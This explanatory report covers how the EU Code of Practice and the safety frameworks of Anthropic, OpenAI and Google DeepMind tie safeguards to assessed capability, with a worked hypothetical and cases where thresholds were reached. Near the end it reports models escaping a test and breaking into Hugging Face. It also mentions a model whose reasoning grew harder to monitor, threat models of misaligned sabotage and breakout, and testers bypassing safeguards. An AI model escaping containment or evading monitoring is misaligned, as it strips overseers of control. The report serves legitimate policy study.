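Last, the provider monitors the model after release through channels such as user feedback, incident reports and rewards for finding flaws. The provider must generally give some independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against them if they follow certain rules, and normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

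### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

The provider compares the results with its risk tiers and other criteria, and includes a safety margin. The margin must allow for the chance that the model improves after the assessment, that tests miss some of its abilities or that safeguards fail. The Code of Practice lets the provider decide how large the margin should be.

Tier 2 is defined as completing 50% of the 40-hour tasks, but Tern's provider applies a margin of 15 percentage points and treats a model as Tier 2 once it completes 35%. The provider's own result of 28% would have kept Tern in Tier 1, but the external evaluator's result of 42% puts it in Tier 2.

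Without new safeguards, the provider expects 40 extra attacks, above its limit of five, so it cannot release Tern yet. The Code's options include restricting access, adding safeguards and not releasing the model. If the model were already on the market, the provider might have to withdraw it. The same test applies to continuing to develop or use a model, so a company cannot avoid it by keeping a dangerous model to itself.

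The provider adds identity checks and a filter that blocks requests for help with attacks. Testers who pose as criminals get past these safeguards in 20% of their attempts. After the provider also starts to suspend suspicious accounts automatically, they succeed in 10%:

Identity checks and filter: 40 × 0.20 = 8 extra attacks a year

With automatic suspension: 40 × 0.10 = 4 extra attacks a year

The provider now considers the cyberattack risk acceptable. It assumes that real criminals would fail as often as the testers did and that its estimate of 40 extra attacks was good. If the true number were 60, the same safeguards would leave six, one more than the limit.

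It must also decide whether Tern's overall systemic risk is acceptable, taking all the identified risks together, but the Code gives no method for combining four extra attacks on hospitals with, say, a "moderate" risk of manipulation.

The filters would not help if someone stole Tern and ran it on their own computers, so providers must also protect their models against theft by insiders and by outside groups without state backing. The Code describes such a group as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. A model is exempt from this requirement if it is less capable than one that anyone can already download.

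### Checks between full assessments

A model can become more dangerous during training or after release, so the provider must also run lighter tests at trigger points that it chooses and justifies in its framework. These tests can be automated and do not have to meet the standards for full evaluations. In METR's template, the company runs them after each doubling of effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods), after each later stage of training, and before it gives the model new tools.

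Suppose that four months after release, Tern's provider wants to let the model work on its own for a week at a time. A quick test shows that Tern can now complete 60% of the 40-hour tasks. Tern is still in Tier 2, but the estimate of 40 extra attacks is probably out of date. The provider has to finish a new full assessment before it offers the change to customers.

If criminals used Tern in a serious cybersecurity breach, the provider would normally have five days after learning of the model's involvement to send the AI Office a first report. It would have only two days if the attack had seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. Such an incident could also require the provider to reconsider its framework.

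The provider must review the framework at least every 12 months after placing the model on the market. It must consider whether the framework still suits its models, including those it expects to develop over the next year, and whether it has followed the framework. If it skipped a test, for example, it must record this and the reason. If there is a risk of further breaches, it also needs a plan to prevent them.

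### The model report

By the time it places a model on the market, the provider must send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report. In it, the provider explains why it considers the risks acceptable, how it made that decision and under what foreseeable conditions its reasoning would no longer hold. For Tern, one such condition would be a publicly known trick that gets past its safeguards in more than 12.5% of attempts, because the provider would then expect more than five extra attacks.

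The provider must include all test results that matter for understanding the risks, along with any available reports from external evaluators. It must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These samples can show why a model failed, which a score alone can hide. For example, a model that failed a hacking task because its software crashed may be more capable than one that could not work out how to start.

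The provider does not need the AI Office's approval before releasing a model. It can send the full report up to 15 business days late if it provides a shorter version immediately and the AI Office believes the provider is acting in good faith. Customers could therefore be using the model for three weeks before the AI Office receives the full report.

Providers must update a report when something seriously undermines its reasoning. They must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, a more capable one will replace it within a month, or it is no riskier than a model they can treat as safe.

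The public receives much less information. A provider has to publish a summary of its framework and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. CSET criticises this because it limits outside scrutiny. A provider does not have to publish a summary for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The reference model can be one that was on the market before July 2025 and never had to go through this process, provided there is no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. This exemption matters less each year because the leading models are now far more capable than those of mid-2025.

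### Who should set the limit

The Code sets no maximum for any risk, so Tern's provider chose the limit of five extra attacks itself. A competitor with an identical model could set a limit of 50 and, if the AI Office accepted its justification, release the model with weaker safeguards. Some companies were already taking a similar approach, and Anthropic welcomed the required frameworks as building on its own Responsible Scaling Policy.

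Critics object that companies are judging their own work. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, argues that providers must justify their criteria but have wide freedom to decide what counts as an adequate justification. Defenders reply that the timing of the criteria matters more. CSET acknowledges that providers choose their own level of acceptable risk, but argues that setting it in advance stops them from adjusting it when they are about to release a model. In 2025, CSET found that hardly any companies had defined such a level.

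The defence is only partly right, because a provider can update its framework. When testers got past Tern's first safeguards 20% of the time, the provider could have raised its limit from five extra attacks to ten. The Code does not forbid this, but the provider would have had to record the change and the reason for it, and send the AI Office the new version within five business days. That would be embarrassing and would probably discourage some companies.

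The framework must also be state of the art, which the Code defines as going beyond best practice. A company whose limit was ten times looser than its competitors' would find it hard to meet this standard. But the Code defines best practice as what providers of these models accept as best, so if they all chose loose limits, the standard would offer little protection.

The Code omits a numerical limit for good reasons. Nobody has data on AI-assisted attacks comparable to the decades of crash records available to aviation regulators, and a threshold based on the models of 2025 would already be out of date. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, praised the Code's focus on outcomes for leaving room for innovation. But patients would bear most of the harm from an attack on a hospital, and they had no say in whether five was acceptable. The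 AI Office could reduce this problem without setting a numerical limit by specifying the minimum safeguards for a given level of capability. GovAI recommends a partial version of this for biological risks, with named responses for each capability threshold.

### Too vague or too prescriptive

*Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) reviewed more than 40 laws, standards and other documents on AI, and found detailed requirements for the structure of risk assessments but "insufficient operational guidance" on how to carry them out. This criticism covers AI regulation in general, but it fits the Code, although the paper wrongly describes the Code's trigger points as fixed compute thresholds. Providers can base them on time, stages of development or access to new tools. GovAI similarly finds that providers have "considerable discretion" over biological risks, and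 that their results are hard to compare because they use different methods, baselines and formats.

Industry groups made the opposite complaint. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the Computer & Communications Industry Association called the final Code overly prescriptive and said it went beyond the Act. Both complaints have some merit, because the Code sets out detailed procedures but is vague about substance. For example, it requires a provider to submit five random samples and to send an updated report within five business days, but it doesn't specify how large the provider's safety margin should be.

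The European Commission has started to add guidance. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, interprets the rules on who inside a company is responsible for risk and includes a checklist. Under those rules, for example, the executive who monitors risk in a large company should not also run its research or product development. In the Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the AI Office also reports on a workshop about the qualifications and independence of external evaluators. These documents should make assessments more reliable, but they do not settle how much risk a company may accept.

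Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points at which providers must make value judgements, such as when to stop testing. Each provider would then explain its choice at every point. The AI Office could compare companies and ask the outliers for their reasons, without prescribing an answer. This would take few resources and make weak reasoning easier to find, although a provider could still explain a bad choice clearly and go ahead with it. The experts who led the drafting wanted regular reviews of the Code, for example every two years, which would let the Commission turn the best answers into requirements.

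### What companies have published

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is the public summary of the company's framework under the Code. It also serves to comply with a Californian AI transparency law, which requires large developers to publish such a document. Anthropic has published a Frontier Compliance Framework for the same law. Some of this information may therefore be public more because of California's law than because of EU rules.

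OpenAI has three tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and for loss of control. A model reaches the highest cyber tier if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. This description is clear, but the public document gives no score at which a model crosses the threshold. OpenAI sets some test scores in advance as indicators, then makes a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence. It has sometimes been cautious, treating models as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. But outsiders cannot check such a judgment as easily as they could check whether a score of 42% exceeds a threshold of 35%.

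OpenAI's framework has no tiers for harmful manipulation. The company calls its approach to this risk exploratory and believes monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. That could well be true, since an influence campaign depends on fake accounts and an audience as well as a persuasive model. However, harmful manipulation is one of the four risks in Appendix 1.4, and the Code allows other criteria in place of tiers only for risks outside those four. Unless the version OpenAI sent to the AI Office contains tiers for manipulation, the framework does not appear to meet this requirement.

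Some of OpenAI's wording is also weaker than the Code's. OpenAI writes that it "may" seek input from external experts, including independent evaluators, whereas the Code generally requires external evaluation. OpenAI also considers a six-monthly update unnecessary if a model's capabilities have not "materially" changed, but the Code's exception does not include that qualifier.

Full model reports go to the AI Office, so outsiders mostly rely on system cards, the documents companies publish about a model's tests and safeguards. Martino Lena discusses two decisions in the card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous task in a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. This was cautious because it risks overstating the danger. OpenAI also reported that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but released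 the model anyway. It relied mainly on the model's alignment, its tendency to act as its developers intend, and said it would not accept a further loss of monitoring. That decision is harder to defend, because a company that is less able to follow a model's reasoning also has less evidence that the model is aligned.

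## How company safety frameworks tie safeguards to assessed risk

On 21 May 2024, more than a year before the EU had a Code of Practice, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks. They signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the UK and South Korean governments had secured, at an AI summit in Seoul. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, along with companies from other countries such as Mistral AI, Samsung, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu AI from China. Meta and xAI also signed. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

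Each company promised to publish a framework setting out the thresholds at which it would consider a severe risk "intolerable" unless safeguards reduced it. According to the law firm Freshfields, each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The companies were to release details of their thresholds before a summit in France in early 2025.

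A company that sets its own thresholds also decides when its promise to stop applies. At the same summit, 27 countries agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, including AI help with biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK government. In December 2026, companies were still setting their own thresholds.

Some frameworks do not include a promise to stop developing a model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 companies. All 12 cover accountability and policy updates, but only eight set conditions for halting development. The other four are Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI, which all signed the commitments in Seoul.

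### How the mechanism works

A safety framework is a set of conditional promises. The company names a risk, such as an attack with a biological weapon, and sets a capability threshold, which describes what a model would have to be able to do to make that risk much worse. The company then tests its models and, if one reaches the threshold, applies the safeguards it has matched to that threshold. A named person or committee reviews the evidence and decides whether the company can proceed with the model.

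According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), its staff use a Capabilities Report to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold and a separate Safeguards Report to assess whether the protections reduce the risk enough. Safeguards do not change the capability rating, so a model that can carry out serious cyberattacks keeps its rating even if filters block nearly every attempt. The company may still release that model, because crossing most thresholds requires more work before release but does not rule it out.

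Safeguards can take months to build, so a company needs to know that a threshold is near before a model reaches it. Anthropic's first policy required its tests to leave room for a sixfold increase in effective compute. The company dropped this fixed buffer in October 2024 because it could not confidently predict how large the buffer should be. It now relies more on judgement, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether it has left enough room.

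### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026. Anthropic still listed it as the current version on 2 December. It has four thresholds:

- a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use known types of chemical or biological weapon;
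- a model could replace the rare expertise that a well-funded team needs to develop new weapons of this kind;
- a misaligned model has enough access and ability to commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely;
- models could automate or dramatically accelerate research in fields such as energy, weapons and AI itself.

Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, one of the four risks that every provider must assess under the Code of Practice. The policy covers only the catastrophic risks that Anthropic considers most important, and the company uses separate documents for legal duties that go further.

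For each threshold, Anthropic describes its own plans and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do. For known weapons, it plans to keep or improve its existing ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) protections. These include classifiers (programs that check conversations for dangerous content), exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who find ways around the safeguards, and security against theft of the model. It recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic expects to meet that standard but does not guarantee it.

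The gap between what Anthropic plans to do and what it recommends is larger for new weapons. It plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, and to advise policymakers on detecting and responding to the most worrying threats. Its recommendation would probably require level 4 security on the five-level scale of RAND, a US research organisation. That level is meant to withstand most operations by the leading state hackers. Anthropic does not promise to reach that level at this threshold.

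The research threshold is the most precise of the four, and Anthropic has had the most trouble defining it. A set of models crosses it if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. They also cross it if AI progress reaches double its normal rate, probably because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. Suppose that compute and methods each normally improve threefold in a year:

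Normal progress in one year: 3 × 3 = 9-fold

Double the rate, or two years' progress in one: 9 × 9 = 81-fold

In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that only the overall rate of progress counts. If AI tools made research much faster but a shortage of chips cancelled out the gain, the models would not cross the threshold this way. Anthropic reasons that progress would then probably continue at its existing pace. This test is a sensible way to detect runaway progress, but models could do a large share of a company's research without crossing the threshold.

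At this threshold, Anthropic plans to log all its critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It also plans to test its own safeguards better than outsiders can. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company reached a version of that goal in October 2026, when it compared an automated system for finding ways past its biological weapons classifiers with the results of its reward programme. The industry recommendation goes further and would require a developer to show that even its own chief executive could not use the models to cause a catastrophe.

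Much of the policy concerns models inside the company, because a misaligned model could interfere with the training or testing of its successors. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its released models and on internal models that pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than earlier ones. If it finds such an internal model between reports, it must publish an analysis within 30 days, but this requirement does not prevent it from using the model before then.

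The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors.

The approval process changes if Anthropic's case for proceeding depends heavily on what competitors are doing. For example, a rival might release a model that raises the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack from 1% to 3%, while Anthropic's new model would add another 0.2 percentage points. Because Anthropic's contribution to the high total risk is small, it could proceed, but it would have to publish its reasoning, including the benefits and its efforts to encourage regulation, and both the board and the Trust would have to approve. The weakness of this reasoning is that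 ten companies could each use it and together add two percentage points, as much as the first rival did.

Anthropic promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that have crossed the research threshold. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies when a careless competitor is close behind, which is probably when the pressure to hurry is greatest. The company can still pause for other reasons. In November 2026 it paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models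 to improve safety*.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets capability thresholds in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It concerns only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A risk gets a threshold only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what was possible without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

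Requiring risks to be measurable keeps the framework practical, but it can exclude risks because nobody knows how to test for them. OpenAI puts several of these in a research category, including nuclear threats and a model's ability to undermine its own safeguards. It removed persuasion from the framework and instead handles it through rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz rejects OpenAI's argument for the removal. He points out that the framework's first version had a Critical threshold for content that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests.

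Each of the three areas has two levels, High for models that significantly increase an existing danger and Critical for models that create an unprecedented kind of danger. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to create known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI must then protect the model against theft, and must have strong safeguards against misuse before releasing it to outsiders.

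The safeguards OpenAI requires at High differ by area. A model that is High for cyberattacks also needs safeguards against misalignment before OpenAI uses it internally on a large scale, since it might break out of the systems that monitor it. A model is High for self-improvement if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, and this rating requires only security controls.

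At the Critical level, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards, even if it never plans to release the model. This is the strictest rule in any of the three frameworks, but OpenAI had not worked out the safeguards that would end the halt. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticised this gap soon after the framework's publication. The gap became a practical problem in September 2026, when OpenAI rated its Astra model Critical for cyberattacks, its first model at that level, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

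OpenAI and Anthropic set different thresholds for the automation of AI research. OpenAI rates a model Critical for self-improvement if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that comparable progress took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. If automation tripled a company's rate of progress and further acceleration seemed likely, the company would reach Anthropic's threshold of double the normal rate but not OpenAI's fivefold threshold. If progress became six times as fast, OpenAI would have to halt development, while Anthropic would generally have to carry out its planned safeguards and publish its reasoning.

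The Safety Advisory Group, a team of senior OpenAI staff, reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. It cannot block a release, because OpenAI's leadership makes the decision. A committee of the board oversees that decision.

If a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may change its requirements. It would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed, publicly announce the adjustment, establish that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Suppose OpenAI's filters had to stop 99% of dangerous requests and the competitor's stopped 80%. OpenAI could argue for lowering its requirement to 90%, which would still be more protective than the competitor's filters but would let through ten times as many dangerous requests as before.

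OpenAI is rewriting the framework. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that most of it dates from December 2023 and no longer suits the systems the company is building. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documents before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. This would move the safety decision earlier, from release to training. The company does not appear to have published a new framework by early December, so the April 2025 version still applies.

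### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) sets them for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. It also takes an exploratory approach to models that might learn to evade human control. OpenAI leaves out manipulation, and Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks.

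In the 2025 version, a model reaches the critical level for weapons if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". The company judges this using reference scenarios. This wording refers to expected harm, so it is closer to the AI Act's definition of risk than OpenAI's or Anthropic's wording, which mainly describes what a model can do. It is also harder to test, because the result depends on how many people would try to use the model's help and how many would succeed.

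Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated 17 April 2026, adds Tracked Capability Levels in some areas. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, in the newsletter Frontier Risk, these levels trigger assessment and safeguards once a risk is significant but before it becomes critical. With a single threshold, a company has no formal duty to do more for a model that falls just below it. The extra level reduces this problem, although someone still has to decide where "significant" begins.

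The new version also raises the security standard for misuse risks to what the company calls Security Level 2+. This standard consists of level 2 of RAND's scale plus protection against insiders and well-resourced groups without state backing. It is well below level 4, which Anthropic recommends to the industry for models that could help develop new biological weapons.

According to a summary by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' policies, an internal governance body at Google DeepMind must approve a safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable) before the company can release a model widely. Google DeepMind (2025) extended this approach to large-scale internal use of models that reach its critical levels for AI research. The extension does not cover models that are dangerous only because they could help make weapons, probably because the main threat from those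 models comes from outside users.

ConductAtlas also notes Google DeepMind's position that its security measures provide their full benefit only if the rest of the industry adopts them. This is true of model theft, since a thief can steal from the least secure developer. But outsiders can learn little from this position about what the company would do if a rival released a similar model with weaker protection.

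### The frameworks compared

The table compares the main terms of the three frameworks.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025, under revision | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Risks with thresholds | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned models, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research |
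| Duty at a threshold | Apply planned safeguards and explain the remaining risk in a Risk Report | High: security controls, and usually safeguards before release. Critical: halt development until adequate safeguards exist on paper | Meet a security standard and approve a safety case before wide release |
| Internal use | Public reports on internal models with significantly greater risks | Security controls at High, further safeguards for large-scale use at High for cyberattacks, all development at Critical | Large-scale use of models at critical levels for AI research |
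| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, plus the board and Trust if competitors' risks are central to the case | Company leadership, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group | An internal governance body |
| If a competitor moves first | May go ahead if it explains why | May relax its requirements under four conditions | Notes that security measures depend on wide adoption |

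Meta's framework of February 2025 instead starts from catastrophic outcomes and places a model at the top risk level if it would "uniquely enable" one of them. Meta would stop developing such a model if it could not reduce the risk. It would not release a model that gave significant help toward such an outcome but was not enough on its own to enable it. If another company's model already made the same outcome possible, Meta could argue that its own model did not "uniquely" enable it and so did not reach the top level.

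In August 2025, xAI required its model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biological and chemical weapons. This threshold is easier to check than "meaningful assistance", but it measures how often the model refuses, not how much it could help someone who got past the refusals. METR's comparison does not list xAI among the companies whose policies cover how often to test models or how to bring out their full abilities.

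None of the 12 companies that METR compared is Chinese, although Zhipu AI signed the Seoul commitments. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that trains its own models, published a framework with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025. The framework sets yellow lines as early warnings and red lines to mark intolerable risk. Staff from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and MiniMax contributed to the World Internet Conference report that recommends setting capability thresholds in advance, but their employers are not obliged to follow it.

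### One biological test, different duties

A hypothetical test shows how much the wording matters. Researchers ask volunteers with science degrees to plan a harmless project that stands in for making a known biological weapon. The volunteers get 20% of the steps right with the tools of 2021, 55% with AI models already on sale, and 60% with a new model running without its safeguards.

OpenAI has to compare the new model with the tools of 2021, so the improvement is 40 percentage points and the model would very likely count as High. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons and Google DeepMind's 2025 wording do not name a baseline year. If those companies compared the new model with existing ones, the improvement would be only 5 points, and they could conclude that it made little difference. OpenAI's fixed date is the better choice here because, without one, each model in a long series could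 seem only slightly more dangerous than the last, and none would cross the threshold.

The thresholds also cover different parts of an attack. OpenAI asks whether novices could create a weapon, while Anthropic asks whether they could make or obtain one, use it and potentially cause catastrophic damage. A model that helped novices make a weapon but not use it might cross OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's.

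If all three companies nevertheless decide that the model has crossed their threshold, their duties are fairly similar. Each has to protect the model against theft and add safeguards against misuse before general release, and each can continue to develop it. They differ mainly in who gives permission.

The companies' duties would differ much more if further tests showed that the model could also help experts develop a new pathogen as dangerous as the virus that caused COVID-19. OpenAI would probably rate the model Critical and would then have to halt development. Anthropic could continue, but it would extend its existing protections to more kinds of scientific questions, study the most likely threats and share its advice with policymakers. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework has no higher level for biological weapons, so the model would go through the same kind of review as before,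 although the reviewers could ask for a stronger safety case.

Companies can do more than these duties require. But a government that knew only that a model had "crossed the biological threshold" could not tell whether its developer had stopped work or added another filter.

### Why companies make conditional promises

Anthropic believes that the governance of AI risks should be "proportional, iterative, and exportable". Proportional commitments limit the burden of safeguards to models dangerous enough to need them. For example, OpenAI's newest monitoring checks every token and adds roughly 20% to the compute a task requires, according to Constantin. OpenAI requires this monitoring for reinforcement learning only when the model is at least as capable as its Sol model.

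Conditional promises also give a company a reason to prepare, because if it cannot release its next model until the safeguards work, staff who want the release have an interest in finishing them. Anthropic considers this pressure one of the successes of its earlier policies. A strict rule is also easier to accept while the danger is hypothetical, but changing it becomes tempting later, when following it would delay a valuable product.

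Critics object that the thresholds are too vague and too easy to revise. Words such as "significantly" and "meaningful" leave the decision to the company that profits from the release. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of its research threshold, but conceded that ruling this out required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Between then and July, it replaced that threshold and revised the new definition twice. It also rewrote its threshold for new biological weapons.

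The promise has also changed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the original policy committed the company to pause if those safeguards were not ready. Under the current policy, Anthropic says it cannot unilaterally commit to following its recommendations for the industry. This is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise, which Freshfields summarises without any exception for what competitors do.

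The companies reply that rigid rules can make safety work worse. Anthropic found that testing every three months led its teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones, so it extended the interval to six months. It also argues that tests fixed in advance may miss new dangers, and that the most accurate tests change too often for the board to approve each one. The board must still approve changes to the policy after consulting the Trust, and Anthropic publishes each revised version with a list of what changed.

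This is a good reason to change the tests, since nobody should have to rely on a test they know is poor, but a weaker reason to change what happens when a model fails one. Anthropic could have improved its measurements and kept its unconditional promise to stop. It dropped that promise mainly because of competition, arguing that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That may be right, but it is an argument for rules that bind every developer, which a company's own policy cannot provide, however well written.

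## What companies did when a threshold was reached

Several times since May 2025, an Anthropic or OpenAI model has reached, or may have reached, one of its developer's capability thresholds. In most cases the company released the model with stronger safeguards. However, some of the most cautious decisions concerned dangers for which the company's framework had no threshold.

### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 protections, which it had not used for any earlier model. The company had tested whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It had not determined that Opus 4 reached the threshold for ASL-3, but it could not rule this out. Anthropic explained that its policy required the stronger protections unless it had established that a model was far enough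 below the threshold.

Anthropic's earlier models had only ASL-2 protections, which included defences against opportunistic theft and training to refuse dangerous requests about weapons. ASL-3 is meant to withstand sophisticated non-state attackers.

The rule put the burden of proof on the company, since an unclear test result led to more protection. Early preparation made the rule easier for Anthropic to follow. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company began work on the safeguards because it expected its next models to come closer to the threshold, although Claude Sonnet 3.7, then its most recent model, did not need them. Anthropic could therefore release Opus 4 with the safeguards in place, so the case does not show what it would have done if the safeguards had been months from completion.

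*Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, accused the company of weakening its promises around the time of the launch. It also noted that Anthropic's policy was voluntary because the United States had no binding rules for such models.

### OpenAI's first High rating in biology

Two months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, which can gather data, create spreadsheets and book travel for a user. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first product OpenAI had classified as High for biological risk. OpenAI said in its *ChatGPT agent system card* that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. It chose the High rating as a precaution and activated the safeguards its framework requires at that level.

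The test scores do not explain the change of rating. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the agent performed about as well as older models such as o3 on OpenAI's tests of dangerous capabilities. Either OpenAI had not been cautious enough about the older models or it was being especially cautious with the new one. The post also notes that OpenAI was now arguing that safeguards made its product safe, whereas it had previously argued that its models lacked dangerous capabilities. To check the newer argument, outsiders need to know how well the safeguards work as well as what the model can do.

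### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of a sharp increase in its hacking ability. Under Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations to help them secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding such flaws was less clear.

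Anthropic's policy does not appear to have required this restriction, because it has no threshold for cyberattacks. Anyone relying on the policy to predict how Anthropic would release the model would probably have been wrong. The decision reflects well on the company, but Anthropic could have reversed it at any time without breaking a published promise.

The restriction on models of this class lasted about two months. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use, with safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). This lets the company sell the stronger model widely while withholding its help with some sensitive tasks. The safeguards work only if the system recognises those tasks, and legitimate security researchers may get worse answers.

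Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that the Trump administration had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, one customer at a time, because of security concerns. OpenAI had given GPT-5.6 Sol a High rating for cyberattacks, and its framework allows general release at that level once the safeguards are good enough.

### GPT-6 Astra, the first Critical model

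In August 2026, OpenAI first had to consider its rule on halting development at the Critical level. It described the following four weeks in several posts, beginning with *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI announced or did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules |
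| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the largest run |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical for cyberattacks and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

According to Fortune (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its development in response to safety concerns. The company acted before it was sure of the rating. OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the pause had caused great expense and delayed its research, and that a significant number of Astra and other cyber-related workloads were still paused.

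OpenAI paused the large training run for Astra but never stopped all work on the model. It continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls, and by the time it confirmed the Critical rating, it had already restarted the large run. It therefore announced on the same day that Astra had reached the threshold and that the safeguards were good enough. This may have complied with the framework, which requires a halt only until the safeguards are specified in writing, but OpenAI still decided for itself how much work to stop and when the safeguards were adequate.

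It is also unclear how much of the two-week pause in training was due to the framework. The pause followed a July incident in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not involved in the incident, but OpenAI used the pause to secure its research systems. OpenAI might have paused that training even if Astra had been much worse at hacking.

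The evidence for the Critical rating was strong. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws. In trials led by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system.

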